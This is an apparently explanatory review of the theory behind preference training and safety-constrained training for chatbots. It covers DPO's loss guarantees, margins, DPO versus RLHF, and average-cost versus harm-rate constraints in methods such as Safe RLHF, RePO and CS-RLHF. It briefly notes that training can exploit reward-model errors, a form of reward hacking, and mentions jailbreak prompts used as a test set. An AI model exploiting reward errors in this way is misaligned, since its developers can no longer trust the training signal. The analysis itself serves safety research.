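The last term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO therefore sets $h=\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ and minimises the logistic loss directly over $\pi$. The quantity $\beta h$ is the policy's *implicit reward*.

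### When the logistic loss finds the true order

If annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\eta$, the expected logistic loss on the pair is lowest when $\beta$ times the score difference equals the log-odds of $\eta$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these log-odds are $r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')$, so the scores $h=r^*/\beta$ minimise the loss on every pair at once. If the model class contains these scores, minimising the loss recovers the true order and achieves the lowest possible misranking rate. The surrogate's minimizability gap is then zero, as Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap*, so the earlier logistic bound also applies to the excess misranking rate.

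Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, the loss can produce the wrong order even if the scores can be any function of prompt and answer. With three answers, any two of the pairwise score differences determine the third, so training can't set each difference to its best value separately.

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank a refusal first, a limited answer second and a full answer last. The other 40% rank the limited answer first, the full answer second and the refusal last. The refusal then wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative, and the limited answer always beats the full one. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the order with the fewest errors puts the refusal first and has a misranking rate of 26.7%. However, the scores that minimize the logistic loss (with $\beta=1$) are about 0 for the refusal, 0.31 for the limited answer and $-1.24$ for the full answer. These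 scores put the limited answer first, which gives a misranking rate of 33.3%.

This happens because the minimiser must predict the right total number of wins for each answer, and the limited answer has the most. Mohri and Zhong cite Gölz and colleagues, who compare DPO to a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up such wins. The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. The refusal would come first if annotators compared it with the limited answer more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs.

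### One pair that defeats every uniform bound

Mohri and Zhong's main negative result concerns $\mathcal H$-consistency, the guarantee relative to the best model in a class. They call a class *equicontinuous* if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, at least one prompt has two different answers whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every model in the class. The usual definition instead requires all functions in the class to vary little over short distances. They also assume that the class contains the model that scores everything zero and that, for any pair of answers, it contains a model for each possible ranking.

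The proof uses a population with one such pair, on which all annotators agree. Some model ranks it correctly, so the lowest misranking rate is 0. The model that scores everything zero produces a tie, which the definition counts as an error for one of the two labels, so its misranking rate can be 100%. Its logistic loss is $\log 2$. No model in the class has a loss below $\log(1+e^{-\beta\varepsilon})$, so its excess loss is at most $\beta\varepsilon/2$. With $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is 0.005 nats.

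Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, any bound that holds for every distribution must allow a 100% misranking rate at any positive excess loss, however small. The argument also works without the tie, because a model that ranks the two answers in the wrong order has an excess loss of at most $\beta\varepsilon$.

The counterexample is consistent with the positive result for the Bradley–Terry model. If that model held and the class contained the true reward, two answers whose scores never differ by more than 0.01 would divide annotators almost evenly, so misranking them would add at most half a percentage point to the misranking rate. The counterexample requires annotators to agree unanimously on how to rank two answers that always receive nearly equal scores. Safety data could contain such pairs, for instance two sets of instructions that differ only in one quantity, which makes one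 of them dangerous.

The paper's abstract states that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but the theorem is only about excess loss. Every misranked pair has a logistic loss of at least $\log 2$, so if the loss itself approaches zero, the misranking rate must too. In the one-pair example, the loss stays near 0.69. A developer would notice a loss that high, although evenly divided annotators would produce the same value.

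### Does a margin restore the guarantee?

Mohri and Zhong next suppose that every model in the class separates every pair by at least a margin $\gamma$, and that for each pair some models have differences of exactly $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$. Write $\Phi(u)=\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$ and take a pair with $\eta>1/2$. A model that misranks it has a score difference of $-\gamma$ or less, so its expected loss is at least $\eta\,\Phi(-\gamma)+(1-\eta)\,\Phi(\gamma)$. A model with a difference of $+\gamma$ has an expected loss of $\eta\,\Phi(\gamma)+(1-\eta)\,\Phi(-\gamma)$. The misranking model's excess loss is therefore at least

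$$(2\eta-1)\big[\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)\big]=(2\eta-1)\,\beta\gamma.$$

Its excess misranking on the pair is $2\eta-1$. Averaging over pairs gives, when the minimizability gaps are zero,

$$\text{excess misranking rate}\le\frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\,(\text{excess logistic loss}).$$

With $\beta=\gamma=1$, an excess loss of 0.02 nats allows 2 percentage points of excess misranking. With $\gamma=0.1$ it allows 20.

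Real models cannot satisfy this condition. As Mohri and Zhong point out, if a continuous model's ranking of two answers flips as the prompt varies, the difference between their scores must pass through zero. Keeping all of the roughly $10^{94}$ possible 20-token answers at least $\gamma$ apart would also require scores that span about $10^{94}\gamma$.

They therefore move the margin into the loss, which becomes $\Phi(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)-\gamma)$. This *margin-shifted* loss also penalises correct rankings with a lead below $\gamma$. On a misranked pair it is at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$, which leads to

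$$\text{excess misranking rate}\le\frac{\text{excess shifted loss}}{\Phi(-\gamma)}+\mathcal A_\gamma,$$

again with the minimizability gaps set to zero. The *margin approximation gap* $\mathcal A_\gamma$ is the average of the lowest shifted loss the class can reach on each pair, divided by $\Phi(-\gamma)$, minus the corresponding average for misranking.

The shifted loss does not solve the one-pair problem. It is also continuous and non-increasing, so the negative theorem applies to it. For the pair with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a margin of 1, $\mathcal A_\gamma$ is about 0.994, so the bound allows a misranking rate of over 99%.

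The bound is also weak when annotators disagree. For $\eta\ge 1/2$ and any score difference $u$, convexity gives

$$\eta\,\Phi(u-\gamma)+(1-\eta)\,\Phi(-u-\gamma)\ \ge\ 2(1-\eta)\,\Phi(-\gamma).$$

The upper bound on the misranking rate is thus at least twice the minimum achievable rate, whatever the margin. If 60% of annotators prefer the same answer in every pair, the bound is at least 80%, although 40% is achievable. Mohri and Zhong conclude that a margin is necessary and sufficient for $\mathcal H$-consistency, but their results for the shifted loss do not support this.

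The paper also compares losses for models whose score differences cannot exceed some limit $K<\gamma$. In that case, $\mathcal A_\gamma$ is at least $\Phi(K-\gamma)/\Phi(-\gamma)$ when some model ranks every pair correctly. For the polynomial hinge $\max(0,1-u)^k$, this ratio is $(1-K/(1+\gamma))^k$. With $K=1$ and $\gamma=3$, it is 0.75 for the ordinary hinge, 0.42 for the cubic hinge and 0.70 for the logistic loss with $\beta=1$, so losses that grow faster have the better bound at that margin. For a fixed $K$, the ratio for polynomial hinges rises towards 1 as the margin grows, although the paper describes it as decaying to zero. With $K=1$ and $\gamma=100$, it is 0.97 even for the cubic hinge.

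### Finite data and the limits of a worst-case theorem

Another theorem in the same paper restores consistency without a margin in the loss. It assumes a finite set of pairs, unanimous labels and a model in the class that ranks every pair correctly. It also assumes that multiplying a model's logits (the scores behind its probabilities) by a positive constant gives another model in the class. Scaling up the logits then drives the logistic loss towards zero, and the misranking rate is exactly zero once the loss is small enough. With $n$ equally common pairs, one misranked pair adds at least $(\log 2)/n$ to the average loss. For 20,000 pairs, an average loss below 0.0000346 nats therefore rules out any misranking.

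The two theorems apply to different classes. If scaling is allowed, any pair that some model can separate can be separated by an arbitrarily large margin, so the class is not equicontinuous in Mohri and Zhong's sense. A length limit makes the number of possible prompts and answers finite, so if some model can rank each pair either way, there is a smallest $\varepsilon$ and the class also fails the definition. The negative theorem therefore does not strictly cover a language model with a fixed maximum length. But the smallest $\varepsilon$ could still be tiny, which would make any bound that held for every distribution useless in practice.

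The negative theorem gives developers a reason not to infer a good ranking from a small excess loss alone. It doesn't imply that a particular trained model ranks badly, because it describes the worst distribution and the worst model in the class. Developers can easily measure the misranking rate by counting errors on held-out comparisons, and 2,000 comparisons give a standard error of about one percentage point.

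### What the experiments test

Mohri and Zhong's method, SA-DPO, adds a margin to DPO that is proportional to the difference in meaning between the two answers, so near-synonyms need less separation than clearly different answers. This could be a drawback for safety, because the margin would also be small when two answers are nearly identical but only one is dangerous.

One experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 pairs of near-identical answers. The final loss was 0.1695 for DPO and 0.003 for SA-DPO. SA-DPO also separated the answers more widely, by about 6.32 compared with 1.70 for DPO. Ordinary DPO has no margin, and adding one can only raise the loss at given scores, although Mohri and Zhong attribute DPO's stalling to a margin it enforces on synonyms. Both methods scored the preferred answer higher on average, so the experiment does not show the failure in the theorem, where a model with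 a small excess loss ranks the pair wrongly.

A second experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences, a margin of 1 and a small set of trainable parameters. After 550 steps, the ranking accuracy was 71.6% with DPO's logistic loss, 94.5% with IPO's squared loss and 99.7% with the cubic hinge. This order matches the theory for models with limited scores, but restricting the number of trainable parameters does not directly limit the scores. Faster fitting could also account for part of the difference in accuracy, because at a score difference of zero and a margin of 1, the slope of the cubic hinge is 12 and that of the logistic loss is 0.73 (with $\beta=1$). Mohri and Zhong do not specify whether they measured accuracy on training or held-out pairs. Human annotators rarely agree enough for 99.7% to be plausible on new comparisons, so the figure probably measures fit to the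 training labels.

The test on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated preference labels, is more informative because it used separate test pairs. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama-3-8B on 20,000 comparisons and split the test pairs at the median difference in meaning. SimPO, the other baseline, has a fixed margin and no reference model.

| Share of test pairs ranked correctly | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
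|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar answers | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most similar 20% | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

These results, averages over five runs, suggest that a margin helps. Isolating the benefit of adapting the margin to meaning would require comparing SA-DPO with DPO plus a fixed margin. The large gain in the last row may also come with lower accuracy on the other similar answers. If the pairs in that row are 20% of all test pairs, the figures imply that SA-DPO ranked 75.7% of the remaining similar pairs correctly and DPO 80.0%. If they are 20% of the similar half, the two methods are about equal on the rest. DPO ranks most pairs correctly in every row, which is consistent with the negative theorem but does not follow from it.

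With Qwen2.5-7B on another dataset, Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, SA-DPO improved on DPO by 2.4 percentage points for distinct answers and 1.9 for similar ones. A separate model compared the two chatbots' answers to 200 prompts and rated SA-DPO's better 58.5% of the time. Treating each prompt as an independent trial gives a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 65%, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. This comparison measures general answer quality and does not test the theorems or measure harm.

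### When DPO and RLHF have different optima

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and exact optimisation. If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the best policy, both methods find that policy. Otherwise the results can differ, as a small example adapted from their paper shows.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt: a refusal, safe advice and harmful instructions. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The true reward is 1 for both safe answers and 0 for the harmful one, and $\beta=1$. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which multiplies the weight of the refusal by $e^\theta$ and that of the advice by $e^{-\theta}$, so raising the weight of one safe answer lowers that of the other. If annotators compare each safe answer with the harmful one equally often, the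 two kinds of comparison push $\theta$ in opposite directions, and DPO leaves the policy unchanged.

| Training | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 30% |
| DPO, both safe answers compared with the harmful one equally often | 30% |
| DPO, refusal compared with it three times as often as advice | 23% |
| DPO, advice compared with it three times as often as refusal | 36% |
| RLHF with the true reward, same policy class | 22% |
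| Either method with the true reward and best policy in its classes | 14% |

RLHF reduces harm here by favouring the refusal, which was already the more common safe answer. This gives the safe advice a lower implicit reward than the harmful instructions, so the policy with the lower harm rate misranks that pair.

The row with a harm rate of 36% illustrates a result from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025). In a limited policy class, DPO can reduce the expected reward below the reference model's, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation, and the outcome depends on how often annotators compare each pair. RLHF with an accurate reward would have increased the expected reward. Sampling the pairs from the reference model would avoid the reversal in this example, because annotators would then compare the harmful answer with the refusal six times as often as with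 the advice. But Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can fall short of RLHF even with such pairs, and that an elaborate scheme for sampling from the current policy does not always close the gap.

DPO has the advantage when the single parameter restricts the reward model instead of the policy. If all comparisons are equally frequent, the reward model gives all three answers the same reward, so RLHF leaves the harm rate at 30%, while DPO with an unrestricted policy lowers it to 14%. Shi and colleagues show that the two methods produce the same policy when the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limitations, although DPO with fresh comparisons from the current policy can do better than both.

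They argue that the policy is usually harder to represent than the reward. A reward model only has to score complete answers, but a policy's probabilities at each token depend on how the rest of the answer will turn out. This can also increase the amount of data DPO needs. In a two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward for the first token, the squared error of a reward model can shrink as $k\log d/n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is around $d^2$ or more.

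The faster rate requires an estimator that directly limits the number of features it uses, which is computationally hard in general. The efficient alternative has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. With $d=1{,}000$, $k=50$ and a million comparisons, and ignoring constants, the rates are 0.0003 for the feature-limiting estimator, 0.001 for DPO and 0.019 for the efficient alternative. The theorem therefore does not prove that a practical reward model beats DPO in the range where the lower bound on DPO applies.

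Shi and colleagues ran experiments with GPT-2-large and safety data, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better when only the policy was restricted, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted. In the first case, RLHF used the true reward directly, so the experiment did not test whether a reward model could learn it. A separate experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons tested reward learning, and reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also concludes that the better method depends on what the models can represent, how much data there is and which assumptions fail.

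### Correct rankings with a high harm rate

A chatbot can rank answers perfectly and still usually give the harmful one. Suppose the reference model chooses the harmful answer over a safe one 95% of the time, and annotators prefer the safe answer with a reward difference of 2. With $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the safe answer by $e^2\approx7.4$, from 1:19 to about 0.39:1. DPO and RLHF both reach this policy. The policy's implicit reward ranks the pair correctly and has zero excess logistic loss, but the policy still gives the harmful answer 72% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.27 would reduce that rate to about 1%, but it would also weaken the penalty for departing from the reference model, which makes it easier for training to exploit any errors in the reward model.

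Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the condition for the best policy to give the winner a higher probability than the loser:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

In the example the left side is $-2.94$ and the right side is $-2$, so the condition fails. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when it fails. Their conclusion conflicts with Shi and colleagues' proof that both methods find the best policy if their classes contain the true reward and that policy. The algebra supports Shi and colleagues. At the minimum of the expected DPO loss, as in RLHF, the log-odds of the winner equal the reference log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. The inequality instead determines whether the methods' shared optimum still favours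 the loser.

Yang and colleagues propose adding a margin to DPO that is large enough to make every winner more probable than its loser. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method won 32.6% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which measures general answer quality, while DPO won 28.9%. Making every winner more probable than its loser does not by itself limit how often a model gives harmful answers. If a chatbot gives one safe answer with probability 0.1 and each of 90 harmful answers with probability 0.01, the safe answer is more probable than each harmful one, yet the harm rate is 90%.

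The size of the reward difference does give a limit. Suppose every safe answer's reward exceeds every harmful answer's by at least $g$. The best unrestricted policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so

$$\frac{\text{harm rate}}{1-\text{harm rate}}\le e^{-g/\beta}\cdot\frac{\text{reference harm rate}}{1-\text{reference harm rate}}.$$

If the reference harm rate is 95%, guaranteeing a harm rate of at most 1% requires $g\ge7.5\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and Bradley–Terry preferences, annotators would have to choose the safe answer over a harmful one in at least 99.95% of comparisons.

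## Does a limit on average harm limit the harm rate?

Preference training changes the harm rate only indirectly, through the rewards of individual answers. A developer can also put the harm rate itself into the training objective. Suppose a judge returns $j(x,y)=1$ if the answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is harmful and 0 if it is not. The harm rate of a chatbot $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ is then an expected value:

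$$R_{\rm harm}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[j(x,y)\big].$$

### The gradient of the harm rate

The verdict $j$ jumps between 0 and 1, but it does not depend on $\theta$. Only the probabilities of the answers do, and they are smooth. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,j(x,y)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[j(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

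This is the *score-function gradient*. To estimate it, a developer samples answers, has the judge label them and averages $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the sample, counting harmless answers as zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) derives a gradient of the same form and notes its similarity to REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm.

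The harm rate of a refusal classifier has no useful gradient, because a small change in the classifier's score usually changes no decision. When a chatbot samples its answers, a small change in $\theta$ slightly changes how often it gives each one. Under greedy decoding, the harm rate changes in jumps, as it does for the classifier, and training on sampled answers does not necessarily minimise the greedy harm rate.

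With a perfect judge, this method optimises the metric itself rather than a surrogate, so consistency is not a concern, but its gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose the model has one harmful and one harmless answer and gives the harmful one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A harmful sample contributes $1-p$ to the gradient estimate and a harmless one contributes zero. At $p=0.01$ the true gradient is 0.0099, while a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.0985, ten times as large. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the gradient takes 9,900 sampled and judged answers. Subtracting the average harm rate from each verdict, a common way to reduce variance without changing the expected gradient, lowers the standard deviation by only 1% here.

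The gradient also nearly vanishes when harm is almost certain, because the harm rate is a sigmoid function of $\theta$ and has the same flat regions as the sigmoid loss. A model that gives the harmful answer 99.9% of the time rarely samples the alternative it should learn.

Minimising harm alone would favour a chatbot that refuses everything, so developers maximise a helpfulness reward $r$ under a ceiling on harm. With the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty and a multiplier $\lambda$ on the harm rate, the best unrestricted policy is proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}\,e^{(r-\lambda j)/\beta}$. The multiplier divides the weight of every harmful answer by the same factor, $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. If all answers are equally helpful and the reference harm rate is 30%, a ceiling of 1% requires $\lambda\approx3.75\beta$. This harm rate falls continuously as $\lambda$ rises, unlike the missed-harm rate of a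 refusal classifier, so some value of $\lambda$ meets the ceiling exactly.

### Safe RLHF and its cost model

Most published methods replace the verdict with a graded score. Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced the standard version in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators compare two answers for harmfulness and also label each one as safe or unsafe. Let $y_1$ be the more harmful answer, and let $s_i=1$ if $y_i$ has the label "unsafe" and $s_i=-1$ otherwise. With $\sigma$ as in the Bradley–Terry model, the *cost model* $c$ minimises

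$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_1c(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2c(x,y_2)\big).$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss and the other two are logistic losses for the labels. If annotators call an answer unsafe with probability $\sigma(c^*)$ for some true cost $c^*$, and their comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same $c^*$, then $c^*$ minimises all three terms. A positive cost then means most annotators would call the answer unsafe.

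Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the first term can push a harmless answer above zero just because it is less safe than another harmless answer. They note that $k$ answers produce $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. However, if the labels and rankings agree and the scores can grow without limit, the total loss can approach zero, whereas any answer with the wrong sign adds at least $\log 2$. The error can therefore occur only if the scores are limited, the judgements conflict or training stops before the loss is minimized.

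Safe RLHF next maximises the expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le 0.$$

Training alternates between updating the chatbot, with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward, and updating $\lambda$, which rises when a moving average of the costs is above the limit and falls when it is below.

### When harmless answers compensate for harmful ones

The constraint limits the average cost, but the harm rate depends only on how many answers have a positive cost. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the chatbot's answers to them have costs of $-3$ and $+2$. The average is $-0.5$, which meets the limit, yet half the answers are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation*.

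Because the average is already below the limit, the multiplier falls to zero and training stops penalising the harmful answer. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If the cost is always $-3$ on harmless prompts and $+2$ on harmful ones, the constraint holds when at least 40% of the prompts are harmless, even if the chatbot complies with every harmful request.

A model with a low harm rate can also violate the constraint. If 1% of answers have a cost of $+20$ and the rest have a cost of $-0.1$, the harm rate is only 1%, but the average cost is about $+0.10$, which violates the constraint.

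A stricter limit helps if the costs have a known range. Suppose no cost is below $-M$ and every harmful answer costs at least $g>0$. An average of at most $\tau$ then implies

$$\text{harm rate}\le\frac{M+\tau}{M+g}.$$

With $M=10$, $g=1$ and a limit of $\tau=0$, this allows a harm rate of 91%. Guaranteeing a harm rate of at most 1% requires $\tau=-9.89$, which is so close to the lowest possible cost that it would rule out almost every answer that isn't extremely safe.

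A trained model can meet a limit on average cost while many of its responses may still exceed that limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, enforce the Safe RLHF constraint with DPO instead of reinforcement learning, a method they call C-DPO. The version they consider best has an average cost of $-0.58$, just under the limit of 0, with a spread of 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed with that standard deviation, 49% of them would be positive. For Beaver-v1, a Safe RLHF model with an average of $-11.64$ and a spread of 10.14, the same calculation gives 13%. These are only rough estimates, because real costs may be far from normally distributed.

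### A conservative bound

Operations researchers call a ceiling on the probability of a violation a *chance constraint*, and *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) takes up the idea for language models. A standard technique replaces the indicator of a positive cost with a convex function that lies on or above it. For any $t>0$,

$$\mathbf 1\{c>0\}\le\max\Big(0,\ 1+\frac{c}{t}\Big).$$

If $c>0$, the right side is above 1, and otherwise it is at least zero. This is the hinge loss with margin $-c/t$. Averaging both sides shows that the harm rate is at most $\alpha$ whenever the average of the right side is at most $\alpha$ for some $t$. Multiplying that condition by $t/\alpha$ and rearranging gives

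$$-t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,c+t)\big]\le0.$$

Minimizing the left side over $t$ gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the cost. For a 10% ceiling, the bound requires the worst tenth of answers to have an average cost of at most zero. In the two-prompt example that average is $+2$, so the bound correctly rules out the policy.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) credits Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) with showing that this is the least conservative bound of its kind. *Two-sided linear chance constraints and extensions* (2015) states more exactly that, for every other convex increasing upper bound on the indicator, some choice of $t$ makes this one at least as tight everywhere.

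The CVaR constraint can still exclude the best policy. Suppose harmless answers score $-2$ and harmful ones $+8$, and a chatbot that answers more borderline questions is more helpful but gives more harmful answers. Under a 10% ceiling on the harm rate, the most helpful policy has a harm rate of 10%. The CVaR constraint allows only 2%, because the worst tenth of answers then consists of 2 percentage points at $+8$ and 8 at $-2$, which average to zero, the constraint's limit. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) and *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) both warn that CVaR can be very conservative in practice. Non-convex functions can approximate the indicator more closely, as *Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Approaches for Affine Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programs* (2022) shows with differences of convex functions.

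A convex bound is less necessary in chatbot training than in engineering. When an engineer changes a design, the harm score of each possible event changes, and a convex bound can keep the problem convex. When a developer changes a policy, only the probabilities of the answers change, not their harm scores. The expected value of any function of the harm score, including the indicator, is therefore linear in the probabilities, and the score-function gradient applies to it directly. The convex bound still has the advantage of a graded signal, since it also penalises answers with harm scores just below zero.

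If a developer uses CVaR, capping the positive costs makes the constraint less conservative without changing which answers count as harmful. With a cap of $+0.1$ in the example, the constraint allows a harm rate of 9.5%.

### Penalising each violation

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), aims for a cost of at most zero on every answer. It replaces the average cost with the average of its positive part, so the objective becomes

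$$\mathbb E[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,c)\big].$$

In the two-prompt example, the penalised quantity is 1 instead of $-0.5$ because the harmless answer no longer offsets the harmful one. Peng and colleagues prove that choosing the worst $\lambda$ for each policy makes this problem equivalent to the one with a limit on every answer.

A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so it never meets that limit exactly. RePO caps the penalty weight $\lambda$ because it never decreases and would otherwise grow indefinitely. With a capped $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the weight of a harmful answer by $e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$. If $\lambda/\beta=10$, an answer with a cost of 5 practically disappears, but one with a cost of 0.1 keeps 37% of its weight. The harm rate can therefore stay high if many harmful answers have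 costs barely above zero.

RePO's implementation updates the model for helpfulness on every answer in a batch, but for cost only on the harmful ones. The cost update uses the difference between an answer's cost and the expected cost $V$ on that prompt. Ignoring some details of the optimiser, using this difference only for harmful answers amounts to penalising $\mathbb E[\max(0,c)]-V\cdot(\text{harm rate})$. RePO therefore penalises the harm rate directly, as well as the size of the violations, on prompts where $V$ is negative, but the extra term weakens the penalty where $V$ is positive.

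Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, a method based on DPO. The cost model used in the second and third columns also supplied RePO's training signal.

| Model and method | Average cost | Harmful, by cost model | Harmful, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% | |
| Safe RLHF | -12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% | -0.71 |
| SACPO | -8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% | -0.19 |
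| RePO | -13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% | |
| Safe RLHF | -6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% | -1.20 |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% | +2.90 |
| RePO | -12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has an average harm score far below the limit of 0, yet the cost model labels 23% of its answers harmful. RePO has the lowest harm rate for both models, according to both judges. The harm rates from GPT-4 are much higher, partly because they come from a different set of prompts and perhaps partly because the judges disagree.

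Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectified penalty alone, but RePO also reached a lower average cost. Across the eight rows, a lower average cost almost always goes with a lower harm rate. For example, Safe RLHF on Alpaca and RePO on Llama have nearly the same average cost, about $-12.5$, and similar harm rates, 9.4% and 8.5%. A stricter limit on the average might therefore have produced much of RePO's gain. Comparing the two methods at equal average cost on the same base model would show whether this is so.

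Another of their experiments is better evidence for compensation. It started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint didn't make the model safer, but training with the rectified penalty reduced the number of unsafe answers.

### The case for averaging

Pandit and colleagues defend limits on average harm, arguing that a limit on every answer would require "brittle max-violation optimization", in which the worst answer in the response space determines the result. This is a fair objection to the constraint that RePO approximates, because the cost model could make a policy infeasible by misjudging one harmless answer as harmful. The objection applies less to RePO's actual training, which averages the violations instead of taking the largest.

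Their own method, CS-RLHF, applies the rectification after averaging, with a fixed weight $\lambda$ and a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E[r]-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \mathbb E[c]-d\big).$$

Their theorem states that if no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. The constant should be $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$ when rewards can be negative, because leaving the feasible set can then raise the expected reward by up to $2R_{\max}$. This correction matters little in their experiments, where they choose a moderate $\lambda$ by trial.

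Rectifying the cost after averaging still lets harmless answers offset harmful ones. With costs of $-3$ and $+2$ and $d=0$, the average is $-0.5$, so the penalty is zero. CS-RLHF avoids this mainly because its cost model is a classifier, trained on safe and unsafe labels, that scores answers between 0 and 1. A harmless answer can't score below zero, so it can do little to offset a harmful one. If the average score is at most $d$, at most a fraction $2d$ of the answers can score above one half. An average of 0.05 therefore limits the harm rate, as judged by the classifier, to 10%. If the scores are also calibrated probabilities on the chatbot's own answers, their average equals the harm rate.

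On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training), the CS-RLHF classifier labelled 14 of the CS-RLHF chatbot's answers unsafe, and 98 of Safe RLHF's. Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness in 59% of 1,172 comparisons, counting ties as half. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results do not show which change made the difference.

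### What the other guarantees bound

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add a statistical safety test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate model under a pessimistic version of the constraint and then tests it on held-out prompts. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit, and otherwise returns no solution. The probability of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is at most $\delta$, provided that prompts in deployment have the same distribution as the held-out prompts and the test's normal approximation holds.

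The guarantee covers the average cost, so a policy with costs of $-3$ and $+2$ would pass easily, with a 90% upper bound of about $-0.4$ on 1,000 test prompts. The limit is also hard to interpret because HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone. Adding the same constant to every cost leaves the training loss unchanged, so training does not make zero the boundary between harmful and harmless responses.

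In 30 trials with $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model that violated the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a violation would happen about 4% of the time. With limits of $-9$ and $-12$, Safe RLHF produced a violating model and HC-RLHF did not, but there was only one trial for each limit.

The same kind of test works for the harm rate. A pass-or-fail test needs no gradient, so a developer can train on any surrogate and then count harmful answers on held-out prompts. If a judge labels 3% of the answers to 4,000 independent prompts harmful, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 90% confidence that the true rate at which that judge would label answers harmful is below 4.7%.

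Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, start with a limit on the harm of every answer. They relax it to a limit on average harm because they consider the original hard to enforce with neural networks. They prove that the excess over the average limit shrinks to zero with enough training rounds and human labels, if the preference data covers the relevant answers well. This guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, so the policy from any one round may exceed the limit.

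To estimate the average cost, the algorithm asks several annotators whether each sampled answer is unsafe and converts the share of "unsafe" labels into log-odds. Averaging the shares themselves would have estimated the harm rate. Averaging log-odds again lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. For example, two answers with log-odds of $-3$ and $+2$ have harm probabilities of 5% and 88%. The probabilities average 46%, but the log-odds average $-0.5$.

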